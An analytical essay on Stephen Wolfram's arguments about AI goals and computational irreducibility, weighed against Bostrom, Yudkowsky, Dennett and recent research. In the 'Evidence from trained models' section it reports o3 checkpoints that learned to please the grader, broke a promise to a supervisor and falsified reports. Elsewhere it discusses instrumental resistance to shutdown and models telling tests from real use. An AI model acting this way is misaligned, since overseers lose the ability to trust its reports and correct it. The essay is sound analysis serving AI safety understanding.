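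Code removes ambiguity, but people can still state the wrong goal precisely. For example, it is easy to write a contract in code that pays a courier for every parcel scanned as delivered, but the courier can meet its terms by scanning parcels still in the van.

Wolfram (2026), in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, applies the same division of labour to mathematics. He agrees that AI is useful to mathematicians, partly because it has in effect read millions of papers to their hundreds and can combine results in surprising ways. But he argues that great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, and that the human imagination, which he places "at the core of pure mathematics", chooses them. He recalls that people also talked of mathematics becoming pointless when he launched Mathematica in 1988. Instead, mathematicians let the software do their integrals and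 moved on to other things.

This is partly true by definition. If pure mathematics means pursuing the questions that people care about, people will stay at its core however good the machines get. But a machine might still be able to choose questions that mathematicians would find worth asking. Those millions of papers also record what mathematicians have found interesting, and Mathematica never learned from anything like that.

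Wolfram also thinks that before any machine revolt, AI will take over in a more amusing way, by giving advice that people follow. He expects AI systems to know our history and tastes, and to suggest what to order from a menu or what to talk about with the person in front of us. We will follow their suggestions because they will usually be better than our own ideas. Wolfram himself followed an early satellite navigation device's directions onto a pier in Boston Harbor.

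This prediction is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people will supply the goals. A driver gives a navigation device its destination, whereas an adviser that tells people what to do with their evening, and later with their careers, is choosing goals for them. Whoever trains the adviser also has a large say in what counts as a good suggestion.

### Training is also a history

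Machines could have purposes even if purposes come from history, because training is a history too. Wolfram's talk contains two examples of machines that would acquire purposes this way. The uploaded souls in his thought experiment run on a machine, but their activity derives from human civilisation. He also says that he has kept 25 years of his email and 20 years of his keystrokes, and should be able to train an avatar on them that does what he does, "perhaps better than me". The avatar would get his purposes from a record of his life, without anyone writing them out as instructions.

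Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), an AI agent learned to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because training had taught it to go right rather than to get the coin.

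Natural selection, parents and schools supplied our goals, much as people might be said to supply an AI's goals by designing its training. Unless people have no goals of their own, a goal can come from outside and still be one's own. In that case, there is no reason in Wolfram's argument why an AI couldn't have goals of its own.

Wolfram has a good case that intelligence doesn't imply any particular goal, but not that AIs won't pursue goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended something close to the first claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's conclusion is much more worrying than Wolfram's. Since intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, a very capable machine could pursue something that is worthless to us. Bostrom also argues that the same intermediate steps,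 such as gathering resources and not being switched off, would be useful for many different final goals.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, discussed AI risk with Wolfram on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), in the episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). According to MLST's summary, Yudkowsky argued that AI could develop goals that diverge from human values, and Wolfram questioned whether it would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears.

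Yudkowsky has often argued roughly as follows. Developers train AI systems to get results, and a system that gets difficult results steers events towards some outcome. Training gives developers only loose control over which outcome that is. For nearly any outcome, a system much smarter than us could do better by taking resources we need and making sure we can't interfere. This argument doesn't require the machine to have a purpose in any deep sense. MIRI (2025) quotes his objection to the phrase "AI risk", which is that nobody would say "asteroid risk" about an asteroid heading straight for Earth.

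Wolfram spent much of his discussion with Yudkowsky on what "wanting" means and whether the word treats machines too much like people. A listener's essay, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, calls the first hour incredibly frustrating but says Wolfram later got close to the real issue. By this account, he came to accept that small accidents in training would probably leave an AI with at least one unintended goal, but his intuition was that an arbitrary goal isn't usually lethal. He compared the space of possible goals to the space of possible mollusc shells, where each shape ends up with some role in its environment.

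If the listener is right, Wolfram conceded a lot, because someone who asks how dangerous an arbitrary goal would be is no longer relying on the claim that AI has no goals. The shells are also a weak analogy, because a mollusc doesn't look for new ways around obstacles to growing its shell.

Yudkowsky's case also has a gap. The listener, who already expected AI to kill everyone, admitted not understanding why an AI would pursue almost any goal so hard. A system could have a modest goal, or stop when the result was good enough. Wolfram and Yudkowsky's disagreement about danger seems to depend more on how hard an AI would pursue its goals than on the definition of a goal.

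### When it makes sense to speak of goals

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this lets us predict its behaviour. On this view, we can talk about a machine's goals without first settling what wanting is. If you play chess against a computer, it is hopeless to trace its circuits, but you can do quite well by assuming that it wants to win and working out what a good move would be. You could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but you would learn nothing new about it.

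In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett applied the idea to the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that is universal. He imagined a huge pattern in it that works as a chess computer. Someone could predict what the pattern will do by updating every cell, but could predict the next move far more quickly by guessing that it was playing chess. The description in terms of a goal is still a good one, even though the mechanical description is complete.

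This limits the goals that Wolfram's observer can read into a system. A goal counts only if it helps us predict what the system will do, especially in new situations. By this standard a chess program can have a goal, but the weather has none, because assigning goals to a storm doesn't improve the forecast. Dennett would not have called the chess program's goal intrinsic, but he didn't think people's goals were intrinsic either.

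### Evidence from trained models

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have run something close to Dennett's test on a large language model. Such models now go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After this training, a model could be trying to do what its developers want, or trying to get high scores from the grader. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart.

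Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one code style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't simply imitate what it read.

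Suppose the model uses a certain style in a share $p$ of its answers after learning that the grader wants that style and users want the opposite, and in a share $q$ after learning the reverse. The measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Each term is the logit, or log-odds, of a share. A positive result means the model agrees with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when two of the other authorities conflicted, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever they read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on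 others.

They also tested a conflict that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
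| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leaders as having the opposite preference. The late version therefore broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the leaders wanted honesty, and kept it 91% of the time after learning that they cared more about finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

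This is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in Dennett's sense. If you assume the late version wants to please its grader, you can predict which way its behaviour will move when its beliefs change. That prediction would have been much less useful for the early version. OpenAI also did not mean to give the late version this goal.

The evidence is limited to a single training run and mostly to short programming tasks, and the versions without safety training differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of another model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader.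 They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the same thing elsewhere. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it goes together with reproductive success. In its simplest form, where a trait passes on unchanged, the equation is

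$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is success, and bars mark averages. Suppose that half of a model's answers mention the grader, that these earn 0.6 points on average while the others earn 0.4, and that each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its points. The covariance is 0.05 and the average score is 0.5, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even though nobody rewarded mentioning the grader. In the paper's toy model, a trait that played no part in the reward rose when it went together with better answers and fell when it went together with worse ones. A trait that no answer showed could not spread.

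Pleasing the grader has the further advantage that finding out what earns points helps in every task, while running to the right helps in only one game. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model and proposes the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when the model rarely reasons that way at the start. The two toy models suggest how a goal could arise from a training history, which is the kind of origin Wolfram says purposes have.

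None of this establishes the ultimate goal of the late version of o3. It might have sought the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these possibilities, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. A model that sought approval only as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

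## Computational irreducibility and whether AI behaviour can be predicted

Wolfram thinks that in general nobody could work out what a powerful AI would do without running it, even if they knew what it was trying to do. His reason is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than following its steps. A new rule that performs ten steps of the old one at once will always finish in fewer steps, but Wolfram discounts this because the new rule is more complicated and may save no work overall.

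### Outrunning an equal

In the 2002 book, Wolfram derives irreducibility from the principle of computational equivalence roughly as follows:

1. Anything that makes predictions, whether a brain, a computer or a mathematical formula, makes them by computing.
2. A useful predictor must get to the answer before the system does, and for that it must be able to do more sophisticated computations than the system.
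3. Almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple already computes at the highest level.
4. So nothing can systematically outrun such a system.

The second step is wrong. Suppose a laptop adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time. An identical laptop can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 and get 500,000,500,000 almost at once. Wolfram could answer that adding up numbers is obviously simple, but the example still shows that a predictor can be faster than the system it predicts without being more sophisticated.

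Wolfram also has a better argument, which is that a universal system can emulate any other system, including one used to predict it. So a system that could always compute a universal system's behaviour faster than the universal system itself would have to be able to run faster than itself. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had made a similar idea rigorous in 1965 by proving that some problems a computer can solve in a given number of steps cannot be solved in far fewer. Wolpert, a physicist then at NASA, later proved that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside it before that future happens.

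These results show that no predictor succeeds in every case, but not which cases are hard. Rule 110 is universal, yet a row that starts all white stays white for ever, which is easy to predict. To conclude that most runs that look complicated are hard to predict, and not just some runs, Wolfram needs the principle's least supported claim, that even simple starting states usually lead to sophisticated computations.

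### Chaos and undecidability

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Irreducibility is a different problem, because Wolfram says that even when we know the starting state perfectly, predicting what a system will do can take as much computation as running the system.

A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, multiplies it by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point, so that 0.7182 becomes 0.182. A tiny error in the starting number eventually ruins the prediction, but anyone who has all the digits can find the result of a million steps by skipping the first million digits. By contrast, nobody knows how to skip ahead in rule 30 when it starts from one black cell, even though we know that starting state exactly.

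Undecidability is about questions with no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. Wolfram illustrates it with a cellular automaton started from several patterns. One dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017, while two more are still growing after 10 million. Anyone can find out what these two look like at step 20 million by running the automaton that far. But if one of them never dies out, running the automaton will never prove it.

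A process can be irreducible without raising any undecidable question, for example if it always stops after a million steps but has no shortcut. If a language model must eventually stop, its answer to any one prompt is always decidable, because we can run the model and see. It is harder to determine what the model would do across all the prompts that nobody has tried.

### Rule 90 and rule 30

Rule 90 is an elementary cellular automaton with a very good shortcut. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, we can count the paths that lead from it down to a given cell, moving one place left or right at each step. The cell is black if the number of paths is odd. A path that ends at position $x$ after $t$ steps must include $(t+x)/2$ moves to the right, so the colour, with 1 for black, is

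$$c(t,x) = \binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

when $t + x$ is even. All other cells are white. At step 5 this gives:

| Position $x$ | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Colour | black | black | white | white | black | black |

With the white cells in between, the row is 10100000101. This is binary for 1285, which matches the list on MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia.

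We can tell whether the number of paths is odd or even without calculating it. The binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when $k$ has no 1 in a binary place where $t$ has a 0, a method that Wolfram traces to Édouard Lucas in 1877. In binary, 5 is 101, 1 is 001 and 2 is 010, so $\binom{5}{1} = 5$ is odd and $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ is even. Since 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, we need only 20 easy comparisons instead of a million steps.

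In rule 30, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour at the next step. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. When the cell is black, the colour of its right neighbour makes no difference, so we can't add up the effects of separate black cells as we can in rule 90.

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below the starting cell:

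1. Does the column never settle into a repeating cycle?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell always take at least about n steps of work?

His team had computed a billion cells of the column, and it had not started to repeat. Of those cells, 500,025,038 were black. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

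Only the third question is about irreducibility. Wolfram mentions another automaton whose central column is the Thue–Morse sequence, in which the nth term is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary. This sequence never repeats and contains equal shares of 0s and 1s, but anyone can work out its billionth term from the binary digits of a billion. Even if the answer to the third question is "yes", a large shortcut could still exist. The obvious way to find the nth cell takes on the order of n² cell updates, so a method that took only n steps would cut the work for the millionth cell by a factor of about a million.

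Researchers have ruled out some very simple shortcuts for rule 30. For rule 90, a machine needs only two internal states, because it can read the digits of t and k together and record whether a forbidden pair has appeared. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that a machine of this general kind, reading the digits of n starting with the lowest, would need at least 8,191 states to produce rule 30's central column. A larger machine or a different method could still work.

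Failure to find a shortcut is some evidence that none exists, but people have been wrong about this before. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute a digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it, though his method still takes at least about n steps for the nth digit, so it would not count as a shortcut under the third question. Apparent randomness can also be misleading. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose central column appears random for 251 steps and then keeps one colour for at least the next million.

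### How hard rule 110 is to predict

Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by an easy procedure. Predicting rule 110 is P-complete because the rule can simulate any Turing machine without slowing it down too much.

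If someone could predict rule 110 extremely quickly by using many processors at once, the same method would work for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists think that some problems in P have to be solved largely one step at a time. If they are right, rule 110 has no such shortcut.

The theorem depends on an unproved assumption. It also covers arbitrary starting rows, including very elaborate ones, and rules out only enormous savings, so many processors working in parallel might still find the result of a million steps in the time it takes to do a thousand. Wolfram strongly suspects that neither rule 30 nor rule 110 has a fast parallel shortcut, but acknowledges that no known method could prove this.

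### From automata to AI

The 2002 book treats irreducibility mainly as a limit on theoretical science. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applies it to AI. He argues that if an AI's behaviour or environment is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that it never does anything bad, and there will always be a "possibility of surprise". The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, but then it "can't make use of the full power of computation". He put this more strongly in Mangu-Ward's 2024 interview, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, saying that an AI restricted to predictable behaviour "can't do very much".

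The 2023 essay also contains a reason to doubt that this applied to the AI of the time. Wolfram says there that data "ripples once" through most neural networks, and that a computation is too shallow to be irreducible unless its results are fed back in. ChatGPT feeds its own text back in word by word, and he suspects that this makes something like it formally universal. But he thought its computation was almost entirely shallow in practice. ChatGPT could already do a great deal, so on his account a system can be very useful without much irreducible computation. His warning fits newer models better, since they reason at length and write and run programs.

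In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for irreducibility in the training itself. He replaced neural networks with much simpler systems, such as a grid of cells in which each cell follows one of two cellular automaton rules. He made random changes to the choice of rules and kept those that did not make the result worse. This was enough to produce, for example, a pattern that survives for a chosen number of steps and then dies out. He could see no understandable mechanism in the grids that worked. He compares training, which uses whatever lumps of computation happen to fit, to building a wall out of irregular stones. On this view, irreducibility gives training enough variety to work with, but it also means we can't expect a simple explanation of the result.

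Sometimes, however, a network's behaviour has a simple explanation. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. Its internal numbers looked disordered, but they found that it was turning each number into a rotation and combining the rotations. The result shows that a simple mechanism can exist even when nobody can see one at first, but the network was small and its task was mathematical, so it doesn't show that large models are equally understandable.

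### Limits on what a system can do

We can often prove something about a computation without being able to predict its result. If a program sorts a million names, we may not know which name will come 400,000th, but a proof can guarantee that the final list is in alphabetical order.

Even rule 30 has some features that can be predicted without running it. After t steps from one black cell, every cell more than t places from the centre is white. The widths of the white triangles along the pattern's right edge depend only on how many times 2 divides the row number, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler explains why this always holds. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility" and says that every irreducible system has infinitely many. So irreducibility alone can't show that a particular guarantee is impossible. That depends on whether the property we want to guarantee falls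 into one of these pockets.

Wolfram says that for any realistic definition of "crazy", nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything crazy. The closest theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's results have a given non-trivial property. But developers don't have to check every possible program. They can design one that they can prove things about, much as Wolfram's 2002 book describes engineers choosing predictable mechanisms.

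Developers can also limit what a system is able to do without limiting its computation. A chess program can search as deeply as its hardware allows, but it can only make legal moves. Wolfram's trade-off between power and predictability doesn't distinguish how much a system computes from how much it is free to do. The chess program is safe because its range of actions is narrow, and it still plays better than any human. Limiting actions works less well for an AI that sends emails and writes software, because it is much harder to specify which emails would be harmful than which chess moves are legal.

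Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish between unpredictability, when we can't tell which possibility will occur, and unprestatability, when we can't even say in advance what the possibilities are. The roll of a die is only unpredictable, but they argue that the evolution of life was unprestatable. They hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, and so can't achieve the most transformative kind of creativity.

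This must be right in a narrow sense for a language model, since all its answers are strings drawn from a fixed vocabulary. But that offers little reassurance, because the list of all possible thousand-word texts includes every fraudulent message and every piece of malicious software of that length, and we can't use it to predict what people will do after reading them.

### Predicting at a coarser scale

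We rarely need to know every detail of what a system will do. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether complicated cellular automata become predictable when we ignore some of the detail. They grouped cells into blocks, summarised each block as a single cell, and looked for a new rule for the summaries. Summarising the cells and then applying the new rule has to give the same result as running the original automaton and then summarising.

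Rule 146 provides a simple example. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. From a random start, the pattern looks disorderly. But we can divide the row into blocks of three cells and record only whether each block is completely black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the row above, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. So after three steps a block is completely black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were completely black before, and we can use this trivial rule to predict the summary indefinitely.

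Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries of this kind for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) points out that even rule 110 becomes much simpler and predictable. But their method failed for rule 30. A summary can also be predictable because it leaves out nearly everything of interest, as in the example above, where almost every block soon gets the answer "not completely black".

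Weather forecasting is a more useful test, because the weather is one of Wolfram's favourite examples of irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that AI can't systematically jump ahead of irreducible systems, and he told Mangu-Ward that neural networks don't work very well on things that humans didn't invent. But in 2023 Google DeepMind's neural network GraphCast produced ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional system, which needed a supercomputer, on about 90% of the measures tested. GraphCast doesn't predict every gust of wind, and it learned from records that conventional weather models helped produce. Still, it forecast the weather at the scale people care about with much less computation than simulating the physics requires.

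### Measuring how AI behaves

For AI, the coarse description could be how often a model does something. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that we can't predict every step a system more intelligent than us will take towards its goal, but accepts that we may be able to predict the outcome with some statistical confidence. For example, a beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be fairly sure who will win.

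The rate of a given behaviour can differ widely between models. In Højmark and colleagues' promise test, the late version of o3 broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one when both had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. We can use these rates to predict which version will break more promises in the next hundred similar runs, without tracing either version's computation.

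Rates like these are less useful for rare disasters. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So it would take about three million runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. The real runs would also have to resemble the tests, and they may not, especially if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

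METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised doubts of this practical kind in October 2026 when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic. The report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought the risk was probably low, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher one. It also attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards.

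That resembles Wolfram's trade-off, since the models seemed safe largely because they were not powerful enough to do great harm. But METR complained about the quality of the evidence, which better tests and more access could improve. These measures would help much less if irreducibility were the main obstacle.

### Living with surprises

In the 2023 essay, Wolfram advises preparing for AI systems that we can't fully predict. He thinks people should write an "AI constitution", preferably in a precise computational language, and that different groups may want different ones. He warns that nobody will be able to foresee all the consequences of such a constitution. Human legal systems deal with this problem by amending their laws, but he says there would be no room for amendments if AIs ran everything by themselves.

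Irreducibility is a good argument against letting AIs run everything by themselves. It doesn't stop people from keeping the power to change a system's rules or switch it off, and that power matters more the less they can foresee.

Wolfram also prefers many AIs to one. He argues that no single AI can end up dominating everything, because irreducibility implies that for any achievement, some possible system does better. But an existing AI could still dominate if it can stop people from building the better system. He accepts that a balance among many AIs might not arrive soon, and that concentrating AI in a few systems is dangerous in the meantime.

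In the long run, Wolfram expects us to live with AIs as we live with nature. There may be an AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and he thinks we should build our civilisation so that such events "don't fundamentally matter" to it. He notes one difference himself: living things have had billions of years to adapt to nature but almost no time to adapt to AI. Another difference is that an AI with a goal might look for weak points in our defences, which a hurricane doesn't do.
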